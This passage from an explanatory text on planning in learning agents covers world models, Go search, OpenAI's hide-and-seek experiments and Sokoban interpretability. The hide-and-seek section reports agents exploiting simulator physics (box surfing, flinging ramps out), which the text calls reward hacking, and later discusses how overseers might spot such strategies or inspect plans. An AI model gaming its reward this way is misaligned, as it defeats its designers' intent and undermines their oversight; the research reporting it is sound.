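| HILP | Latent states whose distances match travel times, and a policy for moving in any direction among them | 100% | 100% |
| HIQL | One policy that picks subgoals and one that reaches them | 96.4% | 26.3% |
| GCIQL | A critic and a policy that take the goal as an input | 93.6% | 22.0% |
| CRL | Which states tend to lead to which goals | 89.3% | 14.7% |
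| GCBC | To copy the recorded actions that led to a goal | 86.0% | 8.4% |
| PLDM | A model, with which it plans | 79.6% | 34.4% |

Sobal and colleagues suggest that PLDM benefits less from good recordings than the model-free methods do because it learns only what actions do, while those methods also learn from the dot's purposeful movement.

With no trips through the door in the training data, PLDM's success rate fell by 45 percentage points, and those of four of the model-free methods fell by at least 70. PLDM's lead over HIQL is small, though, compared with the variation between training runs, which was several points for both methods. HILP, which has no model of what its actions do and does no planning, still reached every goal. The researchers think the arrangement of its latent states lets it join journeys from the two rooms. If travel time between places is all that matters, a single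 learned map of travel times can replace planning, much as the stored visit numbers did in the simulated rat maze. Such a map applies to only one layout, and HILP was among the methods that failed in new mazes.

Planning was also slow. PLDM took 13.4 seconds of computing per episode in the two-room building, while GCIQL took 0.12 seconds. All of these tasks involve a dot finding its way on a flat map, where a model has little to learn. It would have to learn more for a new task with more kinds of objects.

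### Three imagined trials and a real one

Changing the walls of a maze does not make it a new kind of task. In *Thinking agents for zero-shot generalization to qualitatively novel tasks*, Miconi and the Obelisk Team (2025) wanted a task whose solution could not have come up in training even in outline. They built a small grid game with several kinds of creature and object. Zombies follow the agent, and it loses reward when they touch it. "Angels" wander at random and kill any zombie they touch. The agent gains reward from killing cows. It can pick up a "killer block" and use it once, either to kill a creature or to break certain walls.

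In the test level, the agent starts in the open among four zombies, with one killer block nearby. One closed room holds a cow and another holds several angels. If the agent uses the block on a zombie, three zombies remain and it has no tool left. If it breaks into the cow's room, the zombies keep harassing it. The best plan is to open the angels' room so that the angels come out and kill the zombies. Each of those deaths gives the agent a reward of 2.0, so the best possible score is 8.0.

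Training levels could contain any two of zombies, angels and killer blocks, but never all three. The agent could therefore learn that killer blocks open doors and that angels kill zombies, but it never met a situation where opening a door for angels would protect it. The same restriction applied to its world model.

PLDM follows a planning procedure that its designers wrote. The Obelisk agent has no such procedure. It is a recurrent network, which means that it carries a memory from one step to the next. It faces each level as follows:

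1. The agent sees the starting position.
2. It plays three imagined trials of 30 steps each. It chooses its own actions, and a world model supplies the observations and rewards that should follow. Each trial begins from the same starting position, but the agent keeps its memory of the earlier ones.
3. It plays one trial of 30 steps in the real game. A special input tells it that this one is real.

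Only the reward from the real trial counts in training. The agent has to discover for itself that it can try things out in the imagined trials and then act on the result.

It might also ignore them and rely on fixed habits. To prevent this, the team chose training levels on which imagination helped. After 1,000 episodes on ten levels designed by hand, they repeatedly generated 100 random levels, ran 50 copies of each and gave every level a score:

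level score = average reward in the last trial − average reward in the first trial

They also divided the result by a measure of how much it varied between copies. The highest-scoring new levels then replaced the lowest-scoring tenth of the training set. A level scores about 0 if the agent solves it at first sight or cannot solve it at all. If the agent earns 1 in its first imagined trial and 5 in the real one, the level scores 4 before the division. Over time, the training set filled with levels like this last one.

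On the withheld level, the trained agent rarely opened the angels' door in its first imagined trial but did so much more often by the last. During training, its reward in the real trial rose while its reward in the first imagined trial fell. This gap exaggerates how much imagination helped, because training gave the agent no reason to do well in the first imagined trial and favoured levels where it did badly in that trial. Reward in the real trial levelled off well below 8.0.

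Another experiment gives better evidence that the agent acts on what it imagines. The team kept the trained agent fixed and changed only the reward it saw during imagined trials when an angel killed a zombie. The real game stayed the same.

| Imagined reward when an angel kills a zombie | Real trials in which the agent opened the angels' door |
|---|---|
| 2.0 (the normal value) | 86% |
| 0 | 61% |
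| −4.0 | 25% |

The agent's behaviour in the real trial therefore depended on what happened in the imagined ones. With an imagined reward of 0 per zombie death, opening the door can still be worthwhile, because dead zombies no longer harm the agent. With −4.0 per death, the four deaths would subtract 16 points from its imagined score, yet it still opened the door in a quarter of the real trials. Some of its behaviour seems to come from habits formed in training.

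An important limitation is that the agent's "imagined" trials during training took place in the real game simulator, reset to the starting position each time. The team did this for engineering reasons and connected the separately trained world model only for the test. The agent therefore learned to use three accurate rehearsals, which would ordinarily count as trials, so the experiment saved no trials in training. It does show that the agent could then attempt one withheld level with no real practice on it.

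The agent did clearly better when the Obelisk Team let it rehearse the withheld level in the simulator instead of in its own world model, opening the angels' door about 85% of the time. They traced the difference to the part of the model that predicts what will happen next. The part that compresses the description of the game worked well enough. Prediction is difficult here because the creatures move partly at random, and the model had not been trained on any board with all three withheld elements.

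The plan consists of familiar steps in a new order: pick up the block, break a door, and let angels meet zombies. During training, the agent could already earn the reward for an angel killing a zombie. The situation as a whole was new, so the model had to generalise from boards with fewer elements. However, the result comes from a single test level, varied only by random flips.

### Diamonds from recorded play

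The right plan in the zombie game takes no more than 30 steps, but finding a diamond in Minecraft takes an experienced player about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Players start with nothing in a randomly generated world. They cut wood, make a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, make a stone pickaxe to mine iron ore, smelt the ore in a furnace, make an iron pickaxe and use it to dig for diamonds.

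An earlier agent had already learned to do this by trial. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced Dreamer 3, which found diamonds without any human examples after up to 100 million steps of play, with simplified commands for making tools. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, removed the trials. Their agent, Dreamer 4, learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play and did not act in the game until the test. It learned in three phases:

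1. A large network learned to predict the next video frame from earlier frames and the player's actions. This is the world model.
2. The designers extended the network to predict the player's next action and the reward for each of 20 tasks, such as mining a log or making a stone pickaxe. Predicting the player's actions gives a policy that imitates people, a method called behaviour cloning.
3. The policy then practised inside the world model. Each imagined episode began from a recorded situation. The policy chose actions, the model generated the frames that should follow and the reward predictor scored them. A critic learned to estimate the rewards beyond the end of the imagined episode, and training made actions more likely when they turned out better than the critic had expected.

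A further term in the third phase penalised the policy for moving away from the imitating policy. This kept the agent's behaviour within the range of what people do, where the world model's predictions were also best supported by data. In the test, the agent acted directly from its policy without comparing possible futures before each action, so all its planning was background planning.

The designers compared Dreamer 4 with three agents that only imitated people, using 1,000 one-hour episodes in new worlds. The first was Dreamer 4 before its practice in imagination. The second started from Gemma 3, a general model trained on text and images, and the third learned to imitate from scratch.

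| Milestone | Imitation from scratch | Imitation with Gemma 3 | Dreamer 4 before imagined practice | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | 53.8% | 76.7% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron ingot | 4.3% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.6% | 11.2% | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |

The agent obtained diamonds in seven episodes, about one in forty of those in which it made an iron pickaxe, so the iron pickaxe results are firmer evidence of what imagined practice added. Imagined practice raised the success rate for the iron pickaxe from 16.9% to 29.0% and cut the average time from 17 minutes to 13. It made almost no difference on the easy early steps, where imitation had already brought the success rate close to its maximum. More than half of the rise from 0.6% to 29.0% came before any imagined practice, from building the policy on a network that had learned to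 predict the game.

Much of the overall plan came from people. The designers took the 20 tasks and their rewards from events logged in the recordings. One of the tasks is mining a diamond, so some of the recorded players had presumably found diamonds. In half the training sequences, a player completed one of these tasks. During the test, the agent followed a list of 25 instructions that the designers wrote, from mining ten logs to mining diamonds, so it did not have to work out that a diamond requires an iron pickaxe or that an iron pickaxe requires a furnace.

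The discount factor explains why such a list was needed. Dreamer 4 uses γ = 0.997 and acts 20 times per second, so a reward 50 seconds away counts for about 5% of its full value (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰). A diamond 20 minutes away counts for less than a billionth of a billionth (0.997²⁴⁰⁰⁰). The critic could therefore guide the agent only over the next minute or so, and the designers' list linked these short stretches into a plan. The world model's memory was even shorter, at 9.6 seconds.

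Every test world was new, so the agent could not simply repeat a recording and still had to find its own trees, caves and ore. But it took familiar kinds of steps in places that resembled those in the recordings. After practicing in imagination, it surpassed the people it had imitated only by taking those steps faster and more reliably. It also did not have to pursue a new reward, because the reward predictor had learned from examples of each task.

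A separate experiment tested whether the world model could predict the effects of actions in surroundings for which it had no record of players' actions. Besides its normal landscape, Minecraft has two other regions, the Nether, with red rock and lava, and the End, with black towers. Hafner and colleagues trained a version of the model on video from all three but supplied the players' actions only for the normal landscape. They then tested its predictions in the Nether and the End. On two measures of image quality, it achieved 76% and 80% of the improvement that a model gets from having the actions for all three regions. The model could therefore generalise the effects of actions to regions where it had been trained only on video. It did need that video, since a model trained only on the normal landscape made poor predictions in the Nether.

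The designers trained the policy on sequences in which players completed a task, but in that phase they trained the model's video predictions only on an ordinary sample of play. They explain that a model trained on too many successes would generate overly optimistic futures. An agent practising in such a model could learn to expect success from actions that usually fail.

### Accurate models that plan badly

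In the zombie game, a better predictor would have led to better plans. But several studies from 2026 found that predictive accuracy is a poor guide to designing models for planners like PLDM, which compare latent states.

One problem is that a model can predict well without clearly separating the effects of different actions. If pushing a cube left and pushing it right change the latent state in nearly the same way, the model's average error can be small even though the planner can't easily tell the two actions apart. *ATM* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested many versions of a model on a task in which a simulated robot arm moves a cube. For each version, it measured how accurately a simple network could infer the action from the latent states before and after it. It then ranked the versions in several ways and correlated each ranking with their ranking by planning success, so that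 a correlation of 1 would mean identical orders. The correlation was 0.50 for the ranking by prediction error and 0.81 for the ranking by how accurately the action could be inferred.

The same team then trained models so that the action could be recovered from real transitions, and success on the cube task rose from 74% to 84%. When they instead made the action recoverable from the model's own predictions, success rose only to 78%. The predictor receives the action as an input, so it can encode the action in its output in ways that don't occur in real transitions.

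Distances between latent states can also mislead a planner. Two points on either side of a wall look close together in an image even if the route between them is long, so a planner that minimises latent distance may choose a plan that ends beside the wall. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive but Not Plannable*, trained a model to estimate whether one state can be reached from another within a given number of steps. If two states are eight steps apart in a recording, the answer is "yes" for a limit of ten steps and "no" for a limit of five, though the "no" may be wrong if a shorter route exists that nobody recorded. They also trained the model to predict several steps ahead from its own predictions. On a navigation task called Wall, these changes to training raised the success rate from 52.8% to 74.8% with the same planner, and to 83.6% when the planner also used the reachability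 estimates. The method made no clear difference on an object-pushing task with no such wall.

Errors can also grow as the model builds one prediction on another. Designers usually train and judge a model on single steps that start from a real image, while a planner feeds each prediction back into the model. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One-Step Accuracy*, separate the resulting error into two parts. In a simplified form with single numbers,

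δₜ = J·δₜ₋₁ + ε

where δₜ is the error after t steps, ε is the new error that each step adds, and J is the factor by which the model enlarges or shrinks an error it has already made. Suppose one model has ε = 0.01 and J = 1.5, and another has ε = 0.02 and J = 0.5. The second is twice as inaccurate on a single step. After five steps, however, the first has an error of 0.13 and the second an error of 0.04.

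The researchers built on this idea with a model called SALT, in which J depends only on the action, not on the latent state. They trained it on five-step predictions made from its own output. Its single-step error was 1.48 to 2.19 times that of the older model they compared it with. Yet with the same planner, it succeeded in an average of 92.7% of episodes across four tasks, 10 percentage points more than the older model. On the cube task, the older model often rated a plan as promising but then rated the real result far worse. Such failures occurred in 23.3% of episodes with the older model and 2.0% with SALT.

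Planning itself makes such failures more likely. A planner picks the plan with the best predicted result, even if that prediction is wrong, so *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes planning in a learned model as an active search for the model's errors.

### Long plans from short segments

Even a good model becomes harder to use as plans get longer. An agent with four possible moves has 4²⁰, or about a trillion, possible sequences of 20 moves. If it first picks a place to reach after every five moves, it has to search only 4⁵ = 1,024 sequences for each of the four stretches, though it also has to search for the places.

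A planner that scores plans only by distance to the goal can also get stuck. Suppose the goal is four units away behind a wall, and PLDM plans six steps ahead. If the agent moves up to the wall and stays there, its distance to the goal is 3 at each of the six steps, which adds up to 18. If it goes around the wall, the distances are 5, 6, 5, 3, 1 and 0, which add up to 20. The planner chooses the first plan because its total is lower, although only the second reaches the goal.

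*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) adds a second level to planners of this type. A coarse model predicts the result of a sequence of actions at once, and the planner uses it to find a chain of intermediate latent states that leads to the goal. A fine-grained model then finds the individual actions that lead to the first of these states, and both levels plan again as new images arrive. The researchers tested this on PLDM in larger mazes of ten by ten cells. The agents learned from 25 layouts and then had to navigate 20 new ones.

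| Method | Goal 5–8 cells away | 9–12 cells | 13–16 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLDM with two levels | 100% | 95% | 83% |
| PLDM | 100% | 84% | 44% |
| HIQL | 88% | 73% | 48% |
| GCIQL | 85% | 40% | 33% |
| HILP | 48% | 20% | 10% |

These figures qualify the earlier maze results. With recordings from 25 layouts, two of the model-free methods reached most nearby goals in new mazes. On the longest routes, HIQL, which also works through subgoals, did slightly better than ordinary PLDM. In an unfamiliar maze, a model helped only as far as the planner could search with it. HILP, which had reached every goal in the two-room building, did worst.

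The same method worked on a real robot arm. The models learned from about 130 hours of robot recordings, and the arm then received a single image of the goal, such as a cup in a new place. To move the cup, the arm first has to reach for it and lift it, which can make the scene look less like the goal. The one-level planner never succeeded. With two levels, the arm moved a cup in 70% of attempts and a box in 60%, without practising either task. Most of its failures came from imprecise perception, such as misjudged depth, and from narrow misses.

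A second level can introduce new errors, because the coarse model may propose an intermediate state that the agent cannot reach. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics*, call these false connections "wormholes". Their system, ID-WM, is designed to prevent them by limiting what the upper level can propose. The upper level is a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into realistic examples. Given the current state and some noise, it outputs a state that the agent could reach within a fixed number of steps. Different noise gives a different state, so the planner can search for a chain of these states by adjusting the noise. A lower-level model then finds the actions that lead from each state to the next.

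Ordinary noise values should produce only states like those that came next in the recordings, but a planner can search for extreme values that produce impossible states. The designers therefore penalized noise values beyond a threshold.

ID-WM learns which states can follow which from short segments, and needs no recording of a whole route. In navigation and object-pushing tests, it performed 135% better than a one-level planner and 38.5% better than methods that learn a policy or generate whole routes at once. Its advantage over the one-level planner was largest on long tasks in unfamiliar arrangements. The plans again combined familiar steps in a new order, now over hundreds or thousands of steps, and Zhou and colleagues gave the agent its goal in each case.

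## Unexpected strategies in Go and in hide-and-seek

The maze and robot-arm agents reached their goals by routes that their designers could have drawn in advance. In Go and in a simulated game of hide-and-seek, trained agents won with strategies that surprised experts and sometimes the agents' designers. The Go programs planned with a model of the game, but the hide-and-seek agents had no world model, so comparing the two cases helps test whether such surprises come from foresight.

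### How the search chooses a move

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. A position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so there are roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible sequences. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that examines a tiny fraction of these sequences with the help of neural networks. A policy network gives each legal move a probability, called its prior. AlphaGo's policy network learned from 30 million positions in human games, so a move's prior estimates how likely a strong human is to play it. A value network, which is a critic, estimates who will win from a given position.

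The program combines these in a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. It builds a tree of possible continuations by repeating four steps, and each repetition is called a simulation:

1. **Selection.** Starting from the current position, the program follows moves already in the tree. At each position it takes the move with the highest score, which in a simplified form is

   score(a) = Q(a) + c·P(a)·√N / (1 + n(a))

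Q(a) is the average result of the simulations that went through move a, and P(a) is the move's prior. n(a) is the number of simulations that went through move a, N is the number that went through any move in this position, and c is a constant.
2. **Expansion.** When the program reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds the position and stores the priors of the moves available there.
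3. **Evaluation.** It estimates who will win from the new position. AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a quick game that a faster, weaker policy played to the end.
4. **Backing up.** It includes this estimate in the average Q of every move on the path and raises each move's count by one.

After the last simulation, the program plays the move it has tried most often. Its world model is the rules of Go, and it chooses the opponent's simulated moves by applying the same formula from the opponent's side.

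The next versions learned without human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, extended the method to other board games under the name AlphaZero. Both programs use one network for priors and values and drop the quick games from the evaluation step. In training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations before every move. After the game, the training process adjusts the network to reduce

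loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a)·log p(a)

plus a small penalty on large network weights. Here z is the result of the game (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), v is the result the network predicted, π(a) is the share of simulations that chose move a, and p(a) is the prior. The first term trains the network to predict the winner. The second pulls its priors towards the search's choices. If the network gave a move 1% and the search gave it 70% of the simulations, training raises the prior, and the next search starts from a better guess.

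Silver and colleagues measured how much search contributes by having AlphaGo Zero's network play without search, always choosing the move with the highest prior probability. They rated this version on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead corresponds to winning 75% of games.

| Player | Search before each move | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | No | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat the European champion Fan Hui | Yes | 3,144 |
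| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee Sedol | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Yes | 5,185 |

Search adds 2,130 Elo points. If the Elo scale holds over so wide a gap, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Hamrick and colleagues found that searching after training added little in most of their tasks, so Go is an exception.

Still, the network alone was nearly as strong as the program that had beaten a professional 5–0. But the network had learned from millions of searches, so it was not fully model-free. The AlphaGo team had come closer to a model-free player in 2016, when it took the network that imitated human moves and improved it through self-play, using only game results and no search. The improved network beat Pachi, a program that ran 100,000 simulations per move, in 85% of games.

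### Move 37

In March 2016, AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, and won four. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), a log of the match, notes that several of AlphaGo's moves in the second game surprised the expert commentators. The most famous was move 37. *The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go* (Snell, 2016) quotes the journalist Cade Metz's description of how AlphaGo left a group of stones in the lower half of the board and placed a stone elsewhere, just beneath a single white one. Fan Hui said, "It's not a human move." AlphaGo's network estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it, a figure that Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* also gives.

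A small example shows how search can choose a move with a low prior. Suppose a position has two moves, an obvious one with a prior of 99% and an odd one with a prior of 1%. Values run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, an untried move starts at 0, and c is 1.25. Every simulation of the obvious move returns 0.1, a slight advantage. The program tries only that move at first, but each visit shrinks its bonus, while the odd move's bonus grows with √N. After 217 simulations the odd move has the higher score, so the program tries it. If it is worth 0.3, its score stays ahead, it gets the remaining 583 of 800 simulations, and the program plays it. If its first simulation had returned −0.3, the program would have gone back to the obvious move.

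The prior therefore delays a move without excluding it, but the delay can be long. To earn the same bonus, a move with a prior ten times lower needs about a hundred times as many simulations. If the network gives a good move too low a prior, a short search can miss it. Plaat (2020) points out in *Learning to Play* that older game programs tried every move, because a harmless-looking one may hide a deep attack, whereas Monte Carlo tree search deliberately skips some. Even so, AlphaZero lost none of its 100 chess games against Stockfish, a champion program of the older type, while examining 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million.

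The designers also took steps to keep the search broad. During training, AlphaZero adds random noise to the priors in the current position. AlphaGo searched better with priors from the network that imitated people than with priors from the stronger network improved through self-play. Silver and colleagues suspect this is because people consider a variety of promising moves, while the stronger network concentrated on a single best one.

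A probability of 1 in 10,000 measures how unlikely a human is to play a move, not how good the move is or how much planning it took. In the fourth game, Lee Sedol played a move that Google DeepMind rates as equally unlikely. He found it without a computer search, and it helped him win.

The position before move 37 was almost certainly new to AlphaGo, since Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, but AlphaGo had learned to judge positions through millions of simulated games. Its designers trained the first value network on one position from each of 30 million self-play games. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in its first three days of training, and a larger version played 29 million in 40 days. AlphaZero played 21 million games of Go and 44 million of chess. All these games count as trials, because a simulated game of Go has exactly the same rules as a real one.

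Move 37 therefore belongs with the less demanding kinds of novelty. AlphaGo had placed stones billions of times, the position resembled others, and the goal was to win, which was the only thing training had rewarded. In *Thinking agents for zero-shot generalization to qualitatively novel tasks*, Miconi and the Obelisk Team distinguish behaviour that an agent learns by trial and error from behaviour that it plans, and add that most actual behaviour mixes several sources. Move 37 was such a mixture, because AlphaGo found the move through search and preferred it based on the estimates of a value network trained on past games.

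### A model of Go without the rules

AlphaGo and AlphaZero were given their world model. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which had to learn its own. Its network has three parts. The first turns the recent positions into a hidden state, a large set of numbers. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move and produces the next hidden state and an immediate reward. The third turns a hidden state into priors and a value. The tree search runs as before, except that it moves from one hidden state to the next without using the rules. The program is told which moves are legal only for the current position on the board.

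To train the network, MuZero takes a stretch of a game it has played, feeds the actual moves through the second part for five steps, and compares the predicted priors, values and rewards with what the search and the game produced. A hidden state doesn't have to describe the board, and it may leave out anything that doesn't help to predict these three quantities.

After enough self-play, MuZero's learned model let it slightly exceed AlphaZero's strength in Go and match it in chess and shogi. In Go, searching with the learned model worked as well as searching with the true rules, even at ten seconds per move, a hundred times longer than in training. More search helped much less in Atari games, where the gain levelled off at about 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues think this is because the model was less accurate there.

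MuZero's designers also replaced its training method with model-free Q-learning and removed the search, while keeping the network size and the amount of training the same. On the game Ms. Pacman, the model-free version learned more slowly and reached a much lower final score. The designers attribute this to search giving the network better targets to learn from than Q-learning's noisy estimates. The result is evidence that planning speeds up learning, though we can't tell from the scores whether either agent played in a surprising way.

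### Forts, ramps and box surfing

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in a simulated room with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers. Agents can move, grab an object or lock it in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. At each step, every hider receives a reward of 1 if all hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker sees any of them, and the seekers receive the opposite. An episode lasts 240 steps. For the first 40%, the seekers cannot move and no agent receives a reward, which gives the hiders time to prepare. Agents receive no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

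The agents learned with Proximal Policy Optimization, a model-free method that makes actions more likely when the return exceeds a critic's prediction. They played against copies of themselves, so their opponents improved at the same rate.

| Strategy | Total episodes before it appeared |
|---|---|
| Seekers chase and hiders run away | From early in training |
| Hiders build forts by locking boxes together or against walls | About 25 million |
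| Seekers push a ramp to the fort and jump in | About 100 million |
| Hiders lock the ramps at the edge of the play area before building | About 110 million |
| Seekers "surf" to the fort on top of a box | 380 million |
| Hiders lock all the boxes before building | Later still |

Box surfing relies on a quirk of the simulation that lets agents move by applying a force to themselves even when they are off the ground. A seeker drags a box to a locked ramp, climbs the ramp, steps onto the box and grabs it. The seeker then pushes itself forward, which moves the box along with it, and rides over the wall of the fort.

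The researchers had expected the contest to end when the hiders learned to lock the ramps away. Quanta Magazine reports that they had predicted hiding, chasing and forts but not box surfing, and OpenAI wrote that it had not known its environment supported some of the strategies. Agents also exploited the physics in other ways. According to Packt Hub, hiders removed ramps from the play area by abusing the way objects collide, and seekers launched themselves upwards by running a ramp into a wall at an angle. When leaving the play area carried no penalty, some hiders took a box and kept running. Baker and colleagues call such behaviour unwanted and say that preventing it is a task for future research. By the definition used here, these model-free agents were reward hacking.

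In a variant of the game, the seekers had to collect food and the hiders had to protect it. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. After training on about 70 billion samples, the hiders instead pushed the immobile seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and walled them in with boxes. The researchers described this as completely surprising.

Competition helps to explain how seekers could discover surfing by trial and error. Surfing gives seekers no advantage when hiders stand in the open, and when hiders leave the ramps free, using a ramp is easier. Once the hiders locked the ramps away, a seeker that happened to ride a box over a wall gained a reward that no other behaviour offered. Each new defence created a new task that agents could learn once they had mastered the previous one.

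This process needed large-scale training and varied environments. When the researchers removed the inner walls and used fixed numbers of agents and boxes, only two stages appeared. When they did not give the critic a full view of the room during training, the same amount of computing never got the agents beyond using ramps. With the standard settings, the agents in one measurement took 132 million episodes, or almost 32 billion time steps, just to reach the ramp defence.

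### Does foresight produce the surprises?

The hide-and-seek agents discovered box surfing without predicting where their actions would lead, which shows that finding a surprising strategy does not require planning. Box surfing surprised the agents' designers at least as much as AlphaGo surprised the commentators. Both systems played an enormous number of simulated games against opponents that improved with them. The comparison is imperfect because nobody trained a planner on hide-and-seek, so we don't know whether one would have found box surfing in fewer episodes.

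A player that sampled from the imitation network would have made move 37 once in 10,000 attempts. AlphaGo chose it because of search and the value network. This planning took place during that one turn, before AlphaGo had seen how the move would work out against Lee Sedol.

People disagree about how much this matters for judging an agent. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, accepts that agents that search a world model for high reward typically behave as if they were pursuing a goal. But he argues that powerful model-free agents usually do so too, citing AlphaZero without its search, OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, and AlphaStar, which played StarCraft II. In his view, behaviour ranges smoothly from habit to the pursuit of goals, with no sharp line between agents with and without a model.

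The hide-and-seek agents fit this description well. A seeker that fetches a box, takes it to a distant ramp and rides the box back to the fort looks like an agent with a goal, and it adjusts to where the boxes are. AlphaZero's network is a weaker example because it learned from moves that a search chose.

The opposing argument is that a planner can find a strategy before anyone has tried it, as in the five-room example, while a model-free agent usually has to experience the reward many times before it changes the actions it takes earlier on.

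Both positions can be right, because Shah's is about what a trained agent does and the opposing one is about how much experience it needed first. Once trained, a model-free seeker and a planning one may be equally hard to stop. But the difference could be large for someone supervising training, because the model-free seeker makes many failed and partly successful attempts during it.

### What an observer sees beforehand

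If seekers at first rode a box into a fort by accident in one episode out of 100,000, the records would contain about 100 successful rides after ten million episodes, before the behaviour became common. A designer who looked in the right place could notice these rides, change the physics and continue training. In the actual experiment, 270 million episodes separated the ramp defence from box surfing.

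Researchers can record a new strategy without noticing it. Baker and colleagues tracked how far the agents moved boxes and ramps and how many objects they locked. These figures clearly showed fort building and ramp use, but box surfing caused only a slight increase in how far boxes moved after the preparation phase, which would mean little to anyone who did not already know about surfing. The team warns that judging agents by watching them will become impractical as environments grow.

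A planner's new strategy can be complete the first time it appears in a real game. Records of real games may contain no earlier attempts, because the planner tested the strategy during its search. Training an agent to be short-sighted would prevent many such surprises, but it would also prevent moves like move 37.

Training a planner on its own searches also changes its play gradually. Each time AlphaGo Zero's search favors an unusual move, training raises the probability its network gives that move before searching, which makes the move more likely in later games. Its designers could see this in its corner openings. After 47 hours of training, the sequence it played most often was also common among professionals, but it later switched to a variation that human players had not known. Anyone following the self-play games could have seen the new opening long before a human opponent faced it,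 but they could not have seen in advance a move that depends on the exact position on the board.

Before AlphaGo plays a move, its designers can also see in its search tree how often it tried each alternative and which replies it predicts, a record that a model-free policy does not provide. If the program paused before each move, they could in principle reject a plan that no agent has ever carried out. Plans are easiest to check when the tree consists of real board positions. MuZero's tree still contains a readable list of moves, but the hidden states between them need not correspond to any board, so it is harder to check why the program rates a plan highly. An agent may also plan without any tree that its designers could inspect. *Interpreting planning in model-free RL* reports evidence of planning inside a network that has no explicit world model.

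## A Sokoban agent that plans without an explicit model

The most detailed evidence that a network can learn to plan without an explicit world model comes from agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. In the version studied most closely, the board is an eight-by-eight grid with walls, four boxes and four targets. The player pushes a box by walking into it, but cannot pull a box or push two at once. A box in a corner is stuck, because the player can't get behind it. A single push into a corner can make the level unsolvable, so planning ahead helps.

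The rewards can also mislead a short-sighted agent. The agent gets 1 for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing it off, gets 10 for completing the level and loses 0.01 for every step. Suppose a push would earn 1 immediately but block the only way to another box. If the level would otherwise take 50 more steps, the final reward is worth 10 × 0.97⁵⁰ = 2.2 now, using the training discount factor of 0.97. The push is therefore a mistake, but the agent couldn't tell that from the next few rewards.

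### A network with time to think

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza et al., 2019) introduced a network called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) for puzzles of this kind. Each layer of its memory is laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for each square. At every update, each square's numbers change based on those of the squares around it. The standard version has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. It keeps its memory from one move to the next, so it can continue an unfinished computation.

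The training is model-free, as in hide-and-seek, and does not include predicting the next board. The network has no built-in search procedure either. Guez and his co-authors therefore judged planning by behaviour and looked for three signs of it.

The first sign of planning was the DRC agent's success on new levels. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of the test levels. I2A, an agent with a built-in procedure for imagining future steps, solved 84% after the same amount of training. The DRC agent had trained only on levels with four boxes, but its success rate fell by just 3.5% on levels with seven.

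The agent also generalized from a limited set of levels. When it was trained on 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels. For a smaller version with one layer and one pass per move, the gap was 33.5 points.

Finally, the agent solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels when Guez and colleagues made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. It saw nothing new during those steps, so the gain must have come from extra computation.

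An explicit search could still do better with more time. On the hardest levels, a larger DRC network solved 80% in under 48 minutes, while a tree search guided by a small DRC network solved 94% in ten hours.

### Reading a plan from the network

Behaviour of this kind might come from a large collection of rules of thumb. To find out, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of a DRC agent with three layers and three passes per move in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. The agent had trained for 250 million transitions (single steps), or at least two million episodes, and solved 97.3% of unseen levels.

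They define planning as forming plans, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and letting them influence actions. Unlike the usual definition, this one does not require an explicit world model.

The researchers guessed that the agent would store its plan as a map, and tested two kinds of entry for each square: the direction in which the agent would next push a box off the square, if it ever did, and the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict these directions from the network's internal numbers. Each probe received only the 32 numbers for one square in one layer, and could only compute weighted sums of them. A probe this simple can hardly solve the puzzle itself, so if it predicts the directions well, the network has probably already worked them out.

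There are no further pushes on most squares, so a probe that always answered "never" would be right most of the time. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and is high only if a probe finds most of the true cases of a direction and is usually right when it names that direction. The table gives the range of scores over the four directions for the network's second layer, along with the scores of similar probes given only the board.

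| What the probe predicts | From the network's memory of the square | From the square on the board | From the square and its eight neighbours on the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the next box push | 0.91–0.93 | 0–0.31 | 0.40–0.42 |
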